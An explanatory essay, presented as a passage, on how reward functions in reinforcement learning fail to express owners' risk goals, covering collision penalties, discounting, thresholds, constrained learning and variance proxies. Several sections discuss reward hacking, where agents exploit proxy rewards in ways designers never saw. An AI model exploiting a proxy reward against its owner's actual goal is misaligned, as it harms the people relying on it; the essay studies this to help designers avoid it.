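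The figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume several trip lengths and speeds and left out discounting, which nearly all the systems used during training. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. But the gap is so large that no reasonable change to these assumptions would close it.

The break-even rate does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because any penalty gives the agent some reason to avoid a crash if it can do so without losing reward elsewhere. The size of the penalty matters when avoiding a crash takes more time. The LeTS-Drive agent loses 1 unit of reward per second and about 2,300 in a crash at its average speed, so a manoeuvre that saves ten seconds raises its expected reward if the extra crash risk is below about 0.4%.

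Waiting can have the same effect. Abouelazm and colleagues describe how a car stuck behind an obstacle might choose to hit it, because the penalties for a long wait add up to more than the penalty for a collision. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, the penalty for a collision at almost no speed is 500, the same as for 500 seconds of waiting. Training episodes stopped after two minutes, so the agent never faced this choice in training, but it could in a real traffic jam.

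### Why designers keep penalties low

To make 2,000 km per collision the break-even point for LeTS-Drive, the collision penalty would have to be about 4.4 million. Designers have a practical reason to avoid a penalty that large, because it can keep the agent from learning to drive. Suppose a beginner crashes on one trip in ten. It would lose an average of 440,000 per trip by driving and only 120 by staying parked, so it would learn to stay parked and never become a better driver. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that staying parked is the right choice for such a poor driver.

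If the penalty is below about 900, the beginner keeps driving. But if the designer leaves the penalty there, crashing on one trip in ten scores no worse than staying parked for the fully trained agent. A penalty that suits the learner therefore does not reflect what the owner wants.

Knox and colleagues suggest that the designer first set the collision penalty that the real world calls for, then train with a smaller one and raise it to the full value as the driving improves. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives competently. They did not test either idea. Of the teams they contacted, all eight that described how they had designed their rewards had instead adjusted them by trial and error until the trained behaviour looked satisfactory. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the agent for longer than they did while adjusting the reward, so the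 agent may become good enough to exploit trade-offs that the designers never saw.

Sometimes the owner does want a price. Knox and colleagues propose stating every consequence of driving in money, including small changes in the risk of death. For those changes, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. An owner who would accept slightly more risk for enough benefit has no reason to object when the agent makes that trade at the stated rate. The mismatch arises when the owner wants a limit but specifies a price.

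### How the gap grows with the horizon

A risk that looks worth taking in one episode can be ruinous when the agent takes it repeatedly. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10 but passes through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route earns about 89 per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. If each trip is a separate episode, the agent takes the direct route unless the penalty for destruction exceeds 910.

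In this case a longer episode solves the problem. Over 100 trips, always taking the direct route earns about 5,650 on average, because the robot usually doesn't survive to the end, while the safe route earns 8,000. The safe route has the higher expected total when the episode is at least 23 trips long. The single-trip reward left out the deliveries that a destroyed robot can no longer make.

A longer episode makes other risk goals harder to reach. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet all its wealth on a fair coin. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Each round raises expected wealth by 5%, so an agent that maximises expected wealth will bet everything every time. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical gambler loses about 10% every two rounds.

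| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of not having lost | Penalty at which betting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% | 151 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.01% | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

All amounts are multiples of the starting stake. After 100 rounds, a few enormous wins keep the mean high, while the median gambler has lost more than 99% of the stake. The last column gives the penalty for finishing with a loss that would give always betting everything and never betting the same expected return. A penalty large enough to prevent the agent from always betting everything over 10 rounds is far too small for 100, because the mean grows exponentially with the number of rounds while the chance of a loss cannot exceed 1.

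Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), falls into this trap. Their agent started with 100 and chose what fraction of its wealth to bet in each round. They trained it for 100,000 episodes, then ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median run finished with 0.00025. When they instead rewarded the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median run finished with 5,645. The logarithm makes a fall to 60% count for more than a rise to 150%. With this reward, the best policy is to bet a quarter of the agent's wealth each round, a rule gamblers and investors know as the Kelly criterion.

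### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return on the proxy but lowers it on the true reward. Whether such a change exists depends on which policies the agent can choose from. If it can choose any memoryless policy, including random ones, they prove that almost every pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs in which both rewards rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which at least one reward ranks all policies equally. The result still holds if only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are considered.

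The proof is simplest for policies with memory. Suppose no reversal exists, so one policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every score in between. Now suppose a third policy ties on the proxy with a mixture containing 60% of the best policy, but ties on the true reward with a mixture containing only 40%. A half-and-half mixture then scores lower than the third policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward. This is a reversal, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore tie with the same mixture under both rewards, so the two rankings are identical.

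This argument needs both scores to change linearly with the mixture, which expected returns do and most risk goals do not. According to a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, the result depends on the geometry of expected rewards and does not hold for functions in general. If we replace the true reward with a measure of how well a policy meets a risk goal, the definition still makes sense, but the theorem no longer applies.

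For some risk goals, a reward can be unhackable even though it ranks policies differently from the goal. For the firm that promised 95 deliveries in 100, a reward of 1 per success is unhackable because a policy with a higher success rate never does worse by the firm's standard.

The constant 0 and the gamble on −10 or +10 from the earlier example have the same CVaR, but an even mixture of them has a lower one. If a reward gives the two options different expected returns, moving from the option with the lower return to the mixture raises the proxy return and lowers the CVaR. Any such reward is therefore hackable for an owner who cares about CVaR. The same argument works for an owner who wants low variance, with a constant 0 and a constant 10 as the two options.

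The definition requires only that a reversal exist, and training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict because it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change while neglecting the dishes, but there is no need to worry that it will learn to do this by accident. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The Skalse theorem covers finite environments and Markov rewards.

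### Exploitation, indifference and failed training

An agent can get bad results without exploiting the proxy. If the bridge yielded 10 instead of 11, it would have the same expected return as the road, 5, but a much worse tail. The agent would be indifferent between them, and small accidents of training would decide which one it took. Even a tiny penalty for coming home with nothing would make it prefer the road.

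In other cases the agent hasn't learned its task. A courier that drives into the quay does badly on both the proxy and the owner's goal. More training should improve both, whereas it makes the outcome worse when the agent is exploiting the proxy.

To tell these apart, the designer can compare the average proxy return of the observed policy with that of the policy the owner wanted. If the observed policy scores higher, the proxy favors the wrong policy. If the scores are equal, the proxy doesn't distinguish between them. If the observed policy scores lower, training failed to find a policy that the proxy rates higher. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar check for single trips, removing the undesirable part of a trip and seeing whether the return goes down. For risk goals, the comparison has to cover many episodes, since one lucky crossing of the bridge looks good. Few researchers publish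 the figures needed for this comparison. Of eight closely studied driving papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, only three reported returns, so readers of the others can't easily tell whether the collisions came from poor learning or from the reward.

Even the average can mislead if it depends on rare events. In the betting experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the agent trained on plain wealth averaged 115 over 100 test runs, while the agent trained on logarithms averaged 15,883. The first agent's training seemed to have failed even at maximising the mean, but the agent had learned to exploit its objective through rare, enormous wins. When the researchers ran the same policy a million times, the larger sample included some of these wins, and the mean rose to about 48,000.

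Whether a risky strategy counts as exploitation also depends on what the owner wants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the impressions of Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy who played against Meta's agent Diplodocus. When it played Germany, the agent focused early on building a navy and left its border with France weakly defended. Zijlstra suspected that copying this opening would raise an expert's average result, but he hated the idea of throwing away games that were otherwise going well. Dharna and colleagues conclude that human experts keep a safety margin to get consistent results, and that agents trained on expected reward give it up. The agent's play is better if only the average score matters, but it would be exploitation for a team that needs a respectable result in nearly every game. The evidence is one player's account, though it fits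 what the mathematics predicts.

### How large the loss can be

When no Markov reward expresses a goal with several objectives, a designer can use the closest one available. Skalse and Abate leave open whether there is a bound on the worst-case regret of doing so, meaning the gap between the best achievable result and the result the agent delivers. The same question arises for risk goals.

How well the agent serves its owner depends on the reward the designer chose. An agent that only maximises its earnings can fail at almost everything the owner cares about. In the betting game, an owner who wants to avoid a loss could be certain of doing so by never betting, but after 1,000 rounds the agent that bets everything avoids a loss in only about 1 of 7,000 attempts. A better reward fixes this completely, because "never bet" is a memoryless policy and the designer can reward it directly.

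If the right choice depends on the past, even the best reward can leave a large gap. In the errand example, the best policy reaches the target in 75% of episodes and every memoryless policy in 50%. A longer version has a larger relative gap. Suppose the errand leaves the courier 1, 2, 3 or 4 short of its target, with probabilities ⅛, ⅛, ¼ and ½. Four routes pay 1, 2, 3 and 4, with probabilities 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, and otherwise pay nothing. A courier that knows how much it needs takes the matching route and succeeds with probability

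⅛ × 1 + ⅛ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ½ × ⅛ = 5/16

A memoryless courier succeeds with probability ⅛ whichever route it takes. The third route, for example, pays out a quarter of the time, and the payout is enough in three of the four cases, where those three have a combined probability of ½. The courier with memory therefore succeeds 2.5 times as often. With n routes in the same pattern, the ratio is (n + 1)/2, which has no upper limit. Since every Markov reward has an optimal policy without memory, no such reward can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best achievable success rate across all environments. A useful bound would have to depend on the environment, for instance on how much the right choice depends on the past.

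*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a different kind of guarantee. After its method corrects a proxy reward, the proxy's best policy does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. This rules out doing worse than current practice, but only in expected reward, so an owner who cares about the tail could still see it get worse while the average improves.

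## Reaching a goal with at least a given probability

An owner who asks a robot to succeed at least 90% of the time can mean several things. A simple undiscounted reward expresses some of them exactly. But sometimes no fixed penalty for failure produces the behaviour the owner wants, and an agent with a correctly stated target may still gamble in ways the owner didn't expect.

### What "at least 90%" can mean

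Suppose the courier has two routes to a customer. The safe route always succeeds and costs 10. The risky route costs 2 and succeeds 80% of the time. The firm requires a success probability of at least 0.9, and it might want:

- the highest chance of success, whatever it costs
- any policy that is good enough, meaning that it succeeds with probability 0.9 or more
- the cheapest policy that is good enough

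A courier that takes the safe route with probability q succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2q, at an expected cost of 2 + 8q. Always taking the safe route gives the highest chance of success, but every policy with q of at least ½ meets a target of 0.9. Among these, the policy that takes each route with probability ½ has the lowest expected cost, 6, and succeeds with probability exactly 0.9.

As in the errand example, an undiscounted reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else makes the expected return equal to the probability of success, so it expresses the aim of making success as likely as possible. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses the same construction with the sign reversed, assigning a cost of −1 to entering the goal and 0 to every other step.

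The same reward scores every good-enough policy above every other policy, as with the firm that promised 95 deliveries in 100. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a condition for when one reward and a cut-off can separate a finite set of acceptable policies from a finite set of unacceptable ones. They can do so exactly when no mixture of the acceptable policies takes the same actions in the same states, equally often, as some mixture of the unacceptable ones. A required probability meets this condition, because mixing policies that succeed at least 90% of the time can't produce one that succeeds less than 90% of the time.

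The task in which a robot's owner wants careful work in exactly one of two rooms does not meet this condition, but Miura shows that two cut-offs are enough for it. With a discount of 0.9, the discounted count of fast work is 0 if the robot is always careful, about 5 if it is fast in one room, and 10 if it is fast in both. Requiring a count between 2 and 8 picks out the policies the owner wants.

An agent trained on this reward keeps improving past the required level, but a planner can stop there. The planner in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) adds steps to a plan until the computed probability of success reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 in its factory example. Repainting the part raises the probability to at most 0.7, so the planner has to add an inspection and make later steps depend on the result.

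All of this requires the state to show whether the agent has succeeded. Ending the episode at the customer's door is enough, but if the courier can leave and come back, the state needs a marker for "already delivered", or the courier could collect the reward twice. Similarly, a target for total earnings requires the state to include the running total.

The reward of 1 does not depend on cost, so it does not express the goal of finding the cheapest policy that is good enough. A courier maximizing this reward always takes the safe route and spends 4 more than necessary. Skalse and Abate proved that, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward ranks all policies the way the goal of maximizing profit within a cost budget does. The same is true of the goal here.

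### How discounting favours the quick gamble

Most learning algorithms use a discount factor γ below 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out that with this discounting, an episode that first reaches the goal at step k scores γᵏ instead of 1, so the agent trades reliability for speed.

Suppose one route takes 100 steps and always succeeds, while another takes 10 steps and works half of the time. At γ = 0.99, the certain route scores 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. The short route scores 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.452, so the agent takes the route that fails half of the time. The two routes tie when

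γ¹⁰⁰ = 0.5 · γ¹⁰, so γ = 0.5^(1/90) ≈ 0.992

The agent takes the certain route when the discount γ is above this value. The required discount gets closer to 1 as the short route gets more reliable. It must exceed 0.9988 if the short route works 90% of the time, and 0.9998 if the short route works 99% of the time.

A discount of 0.99 has the same effect on the agent's choices as a 1% chance at every step that the episode ends with no further reward. If the courier's battery failed that often, the short route would be the better choice. The discount distorts the goal when no such hazard exists and the designer chose 0.99 because it makes learning easier.

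A designer who knows the routes can calculate a safe discount, but reinforcement learning is mostly for cases where nobody knows the probabilities in advance. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that for some sets of states and actions, whatever discounted reward the designer picks, there are transition probabilities under which the agent's best policy for that reward fails to maximise the chance of reaching the goal. This is true even if the reward depends on the whole history.

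The proof compares a direct path that occasionally fails with a wait that always ends in success. Suppose the direct path takes one step and works 90% of the time. The alternative is to wait at a gate that has a small chance of opening at each step, so it eventually opens.

| Discount | Chance that the gate opens, per step | Score for waiting | Score for the direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
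| 0.9999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Raising the discount to 0.9999 corrects the choice for the first gate, but a slower gate makes it wrong again. Changing the reward doesn't help either. Any suitable reward must make going straight to the goal worth more than waiting for ever, but discounting makes a long enough wait worth almost the same as waiting for ever. The agent will therefore accept some risk of failure to avoid the wait.

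Alur and colleagues also restate an earlier positive result that, for any given environment, there is a reward and a minimum discount above which the agent's best policy maximises the chance of success. The minimum depends on the unknown probabilities. As a result, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), several published algorithms guarantee the best policy only if the user sets certain parameters correctly. Users who can't determine them may end up with worse policies or slow learning.

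### Goals stated in temporal logic

Much of this research uses linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "always avoid the yard and eventually reach the clinic". The agent should maximise the probability that the statement is true of its whole run, which may never end.

Some of these goals require the agent to visit a state again and again. Rewarding each visit can favor an action that is less likely to achieve such a goal, even with a discount close to 1. In an example in *DeepLTL* (2024), one action leads to an endless cycle that passes through a goal state every second step. The other leads to an endless cycle with probability 0.99 and to a dead end otherwise. If the second cycle passes through a goal state at every step and each visit earns 1, the riskier action has nearly twice the expected return at discounts close to 1, because its cycle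 visits goal states twice as often. *DeepLTL* addresses this with eventual discounting, which applies the discount only when the agent visits a goal state. Both cycles then earn the same total, so the safer action has the higher expected return.

Another option is to average the reward per step over an endless run. For a goal the agent has to reach once, a reward of 1 at every step after it arrives works, because the long-run average is 1 if the agent ever arrives, however long it takes, and 0 if it never does.

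More complicated goals need memory as well. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. After its one visit, the car drives round the same loop forever, as it would if it had never visited, so a reward based only on the current move has the same average in both cases. Adding a counter with the values "none", "one" and "more" solves the problem, because the designer can give a reward of 1 per step while the counter shows "one". Le and colleagues prove that a finite memory of this kind is enough for every goal in temporal logic, which answers a question Alur and colleagues had left open.

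Such a goal can be hard to learn even when it is expressed exactly. Suppose a robot must stay upright forever and can stand on either of two ledges. One is solid, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of crumbling at each step. A robot that stays on the second ledge is certain to fall eventually, but a thousand trials on each ledge will probably look identical. For any number of trials the designer fixes in advance, the chance of crumbling could be too small for them to reveal. Alur and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high confidence, after a number of trials that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. Discounted rewards do allow such guarantees because a collapse in the distant future hardly affects the score, but these goals depend on such late events.

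Learning in the limit remains possible. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues works in stages, without converting the goal into rewards. At each stage, it halves the value it assumes for the smallest probability in the environment, estimates the environment from simulated runs, and computes the policy most likely to reach the goal. With probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy it produces is optimal, but the user can't tell when that stage has come. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policy's success rate settled at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability began to converge only around stage 16, so it had found the right policy long before the bounds could confirm it was optimal.

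These impossibility results matter less for a courier with a deadline. If every episode ends by nightfall, the designer can leave out the discount, and a hazard too rare to show up in many thousands of episodes can only slightly lower the probability of reaching the goal in any one of them.

Even with a deadline, a reward of 1 at the very end gives an untrained agent little guidance, so some designers score each episode by the margin by which it meets the specification. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the agent may then favour succeeding by a large margin over succeeding reliably. Suppose a drone has to clear a wall and is scored by its clearance in metres. A policy that clears the wall by 10 metres in 80% of flights and only just fails in the rest averages about 8, while one that always clears it by 1 metre averages 1. Because failures score 0 or less,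 dividing the average by the highest possible score still gives a lower bound on the probability of success. If the highest possible score is 10, the bound is about 0.8 for the first policy and only 0.1 for the second, which never fails.

### Why a fixed price misses the cheapest acceptable policy

To account for cost, a designer can give the courier a reward of B for each success and subtract the trip's cost. (This is the same as penalizing each failure by B, apart from a constant.) The safe route then scores B − 10 and the risky route scores 0.8B − 2. They tie when 0.2B = 8, which gives B = 40.

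| Success reward | What the courier does | Success probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Always takes the risky route | 0.8 | 2 |
| Exactly 40 | Anything, since every mixture scores 30 | 0.8 to 1 | 2 to 10 |
| Above 40 | Always takes the safe route | 1 | 10 |
| Wanted | Mixes the routes evenly | 0.9 | 6 |

No value of B makes the courier prefer the even mixture. With B at 39.99, the courier misses the firm's requirement, and with B at 40.01, it spends 4 more than it needs to. With B at 40, every policy has the same expected reward, so the courier has no reason to choose the even mixture over any other.

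The problem arises only for some required probabilities. Suppose half of the parcels go to the town, where the safe route costs 5, and half to the hills, where it costs 15. The risky route still costs 2 and succeeds 80% of the time for both. The courier switches to the safe route at a success reward of B = 15 for town parcels and B = 65 for hill parcels. Any reward between these values makes it take the safe route in town and the risky one in the hills. It then succeeds 90% of the time at an average cost of 3.5, the lowest possible for that success rate, without choosing routes at random. If the firm wanted 95%, the courier would have to split the hill parcels between the routes, and the problem would return.

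A fixed weight on success relative to cost can therefore reach only the corners of the trade-off between the two. In a problem with many different situations, the corners tend to lie close together, and the nearest one may be acceptable. The designer still has to find the right weight, which again depends on probabilities that may be unknown.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves the same point with a patrol robot that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. The owner wants it to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The robot achieves this if it tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

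Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per step at the base and a fixed reward per step at each site. No choice of site rewards singles out the policy the owner wants. If both are below 1, the robot spends half of its time at the base, so it can't spend a third of its time at each site. If the larger one is above 1, the robot stays at that site forever. If both are 1, every policy earns the same reward.

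Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why this happens and calls the mistaken belief that there is a right weight for combining the objectives the "scalarization fallacy". With a single reward, at least one of the best policies never randomizes. If every policy that never randomizes solves the owner's problem poorly, the best weight must give the wanted policy the same expected reward as some unwanted ones.

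Little randomness is needed. Szepesvári cites a result that, with n limits on expected totals, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states. Many owners will still object, because it is hard to justify a failure that resulted from a random choice. But without randomness, the courier must always take the safe route, and in general the loss can be as large as the gap between the best and worst policies. Ruling out randomness also makes the problem harder to compute. A linear program can find the best policy when randomness is allowed, but even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

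### Letting the price move

A designer can adjust the success reward B as results come in. After each batch of deliveries, the designer raises B if fewer than 90% succeeded and lowers it if more did. The courier starts on the risky route and falls short, so B rises. Once B passes 40, the courier switches to the safe route and exceeds the requirement, so B falls again. The risky route's success rate is on average 10 percentage points below the requirement and the safe route's is 10 points above it, so the courier uses each about half of the time. Over many batches, it succeeds in 90% of deliveries at an average cost of 6.

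At any moment during training, the courier's policy is either "always risky" or "always safe", and customers get whichever one is in place when the designer stops training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this is a general problem with methods that adjust the weight on the constraint during training and then deploy the final policy.

Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weight on the requirement, called a Lagrange multiplier, after deployment. They add this weight to the state and train the agent to act well for every value it might take. Once deployed, the agent updates the weight from its own results and acts accordingly, so the weight serves as a memory of how far the agent is behind on its requirement. With such a memory, the patrol robot can do without the coin. It can follow a fixed tour (base, first site twice, base, second site twice) that also spends a third of the time in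 each place.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1. Its main objective also comes within a margin of the best possible value, and this margin shrinks as the adjustments to the requirements' weights get smaller. They tested the method on a robot that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. An agent that has to relearn its behaviour whenever a weight changes reacts more slowly. In their small patrol example, such an agent switched behaviour about 8,000 updates after the weight had crossed the point at which it should have switched.

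The guarantee covers averages over an infinite run. A firm with thousands of deliveries can use it, because later successes make up for earlier failures. It does not apply to a single rescue mission, where achieving a success probability of 0.9 at the lowest cost does require choosing a plan at random before departure.

Szepesvári instead proposes adjusting the weight on the constraint quickly and the policy slowly. Nearly all the papers he had seen did the opposite. In his simulation, with one state and two actions, the policy settled on the right mixture of actions when the weight changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging between the extremes when the weight changed more slowly. He had not seen a complete proof that the method works, and the slow convergence worried him even in such a simple case. He concludes that the reward hypothesis looks too limiting for problems with constraints,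 but that methods for a single reward remain useful as part of solving them.

### What an agent does to reach a threshold

A designer can state a threshold perfectly and still get alarming behaviour. Suppose an agent has 40 and needs 100. It can bet any amount it holds on a game it wins 45% of the time, and a win pays the amount bet. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching 100, with no discounting.

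The best strategy is to stake everything, or as much as the agent still needs if that is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, who called this bold play, proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that no strategy does better when the odds are unfavourable. The agent first stakes all 40. If it wins, it has 80 and stakes 20. If it loses that bet, it has 60 and stakes 40, and so on. Writing f for the chance of reaching 100 from a given amount,

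f(40) = 0.45 · f(80)
f(80) = 0.45 + 0.55 · f(60)
f(60) = 0.45 + 0.55 · f(20)
f(20) = 0.45 · f(40)

These equations give f(40) ≈ 0.334. An agent that stakes 1 at a time reaches 100 only about once in 170,000 attempts.

The difference comes from how much money each strategy puts at risk. Every stake loses a tenth of its size on average. Bold play ends with an average of 33.4, a loss of 6.6, so it stakes about 66 in total. Staking 1 at a time loses almost all of the 40, so it stakes about 400 in total, and the more the agent stakes, the more certain it is to lose money.

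An owner who needs exactly 100 tonight should want bold play, but one who chose 100 as a rough sign of a good day will be dismayed when the agent loses everything two times in three, since it could have kept its 40 by not playing. The agent is indifferent between ending with 99 and ending with nothing, because both miss the target. The courier behaved the same way when it took the bridge after an errand that paid nothing.

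A threshold can also lead to very cautious behaviour when the odds favour the agent. If the agent won 55% of its bets, staking 1 at a time would reach 100 with a probability of more than 99.9%, while bold play would succeed only 47% of the time. An agent with a threshold gambles when it is behind and has no steady way to catch up, so a designer should test it in those situations.

### When a threshold is the right goal

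A threshold on the outcome suits cases where falling just short is as bad as falling far short. A debt due tonight or a bolt that either fits or doesn't can be like this. If the target is 100 and 99 is nearly as good, a utility that rises gradually describes the owner's wishes better and removes the reason to gamble.

The cheapest policy that meets a probability threshold fails as often as the threshold allows, which leaves no margin for error. If the firm estimates that the risky route succeeds 80% of the time but the true rate is 78%, the even mixture succeeds only 89% of the time and breaks the 90% promise. An owner who wants to keep the promise despite such errors has to ask for more than 90%.

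The agent will also put the permitted failures where success costs most. In the example with the town and the hills, the firm delivers 90% of its parcels, but customers in the hills get only 80% of theirs. If the firm promised 90% to each customer, it needs a separate requirement for each area. (An accuracy target for a language model leaves the same question open: which users get the wrong answers?)

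How often each situation occurs can even change what the agent should do in one of them. In an example from Szepesvári, a robot starts each episode on the left or on the right, and only the first step counts. On the left it can stay put or move, and moving earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 for safety. Starting on the right earns 1 and scores +1 for safety. The average safety score must be at least 0. If 60% of episodes start on the left, the best policy is to move in two-thirds of those episodes. If 75% do, it is to move in one-third of them, and if all do, it is never to move. A limit on an average lets easy cases offset risks in hard ones, so an owner who would object to that should set the limit case by case.

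Some owners who ask for a minimum probability of success would be better served by setting a finite penalty for failure. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of someone who needs to fly to a concert the same day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time, while a much cheaper flight has a connection the traveller might miss. Since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, the traveller should compare expected costs and take the cheaper flight. It is also sensible in this case for the agent to give up once the expected cost of carrying on reaches the penalty, as it will whenever the penalty is finite.

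Their contrasting example is an ascent of Mount Everest by climbers who put no finite price on their lives. Kolobov and colleagues propose first maximising the probability of reaching the goal, then choosing the cheapest policy that achieves this maximum. This is the cheapest good-enough policy when the required probability is set as high as possible. They show that a large enough fixed penalty for failure leads to the same policy, just as any success reward above 40 makes the courier take the safe route.

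The Everest example needs a more careful statement of the goal. If success means reaching the summit, a climber who turns back and gets home safely has failed as much as one who dies. An agent that maximises the chance of success would therefore climb on through a storm whenever turning back meant losing its last chance at the summit. The climbers presumably want a limit on the probability of death and, within that limit, the best chance of reaching the top.

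## Bounding variance

Some owners have no threshold in mind and want steady results with a good average. Designers usually replace this goal with one of three proxies: the mean return minus a multiple of its variance, the variance of the rewards at single steps, or the ratio of the mean return to its standard deviation. No Markov reward reproduces any of them, because a mixture of two policies can vary more than either policy alone, so optimising them requires special algorithms. Even an agent that optimises one of these proxies perfectly may discard money, give up return to avoid harmless fluctuations, or accept a rare disaster.

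### Mean minus a multiple of the variance

The first proxy gives each policy the score

score = mean return − λ × variance of the return

where a larger λ means more caution. Suppose a delivery pays 10, and one customer in ten adds a tip of 90. The courier can hand back any part of the tip. If it keeps x, its mean is 10 + 0.1x and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × x². With λ = 0.05, the score is

10 + 0.1x − 0.0045x²

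| Part of the tip kept | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 10.56 |
| 22.2 | 12.2 | 44.4 | 10 |
| 90 | 19 | 729 | −17.45 |

The best policy keeps about 11 of the extra 90 and hands back the other 79. This lowers the average from 19 to 11.1 without protecting the owner from any loss, since the courier earns at least 10 either way.

The same thing can happen whenever an agent is able to lower a high return. Suppose an outcome has probability p and return R, and the agent raises R by a small amount ε. The mean rises by pε and the variance changes by 2p(R − mean)ε, so the score improves only if

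R < mean + 1/(2λ)

With a variance penalty of λ = 0.05, anything more than 10 above the mean lowers the score. If all prices double, the courier still refuses anything more than 10 above its mean unless the designer also halves λ. Replacing the penalty with a firm limit on variance doesn't help either, because a limit of 9 lets the courier keep only 10 of the tip.

Variance treats returns above and below the mean alike because it squares their distance from the mean. A courier that keeps every tip has a mean return of 19 and a variance of 729, as does one that earns 28 nine times in ten and loses 62 otherwise. Both score −17.45, although only the second ever loses money.

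This symmetry suits some goals. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) give the example of a manufacturing process that deposits material on a surface. The manufacturer wants to deposit as much as possible but also wants the components to be alike, so an unusually thick layer is a defect too. Few people want the same symmetry when the reward is money. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that after unexpectedly large early rewards, a decision maker "may actively seek to incur losses" to keep the variance small. For example, a courier that can't hand back a large early tip might spend the afternoon on jobs that cost more than they pay.

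### Memory, coin tosses and hard computations

To react to its luck in this way, an agent has to know what it has earned. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that this knowledge can improve the best achievable result. Their example resembles the one from Bowling and colleagues, in which the agent receives a random payment of 0 or 1 and then chooses the second payment. Here, however, the variance of the total must be 0, and the agent may instead end the episode immediately with 0. A memoryless agent has to end it immediately, while an agent with memory can always earn a total of 1 by choosing the opposite of the first payment.

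By the stated goal, memory raises the mean from 0 to 1. But an agent that always took 1 as its second payment would end with 1 or 2, never doing worse than the agent with memory and doing better half the time. The variance limit rules out that strategy, and the agent with memory meets the limit by giving up its second payment whenever the first was lucky.

Randomising can also help. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the limit on variance is ½. Without randomising, the agent has to take the first action. If it takes the second with probability p, its mean reward is p and its variance is 2p − p², so it can raise p to about 0.29 before it reaches the limit. Randomising doesn't help if the limit is replaced by a penalty of λ times the variance. A mixture then never scores higher than the better of its parts, because its variance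 is at least the weighted average of theirs.

Even when the agent can use memory and randomness, the best policy can be hard to compute. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with a puzzle about splitting numbers into two groups. Half of the episodes end at once with a return of 0. In the others, the agent faces a list of numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, and must add or subtract each one. The variance is 0 only if the total is always 0, so the agent must find two groups with the same sum, here 3 + 5 and 8. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard, so finding the highest mean within a variance limit is NP-hard too. Limits on expected costs don't create this difficulty when the agent may randomise.

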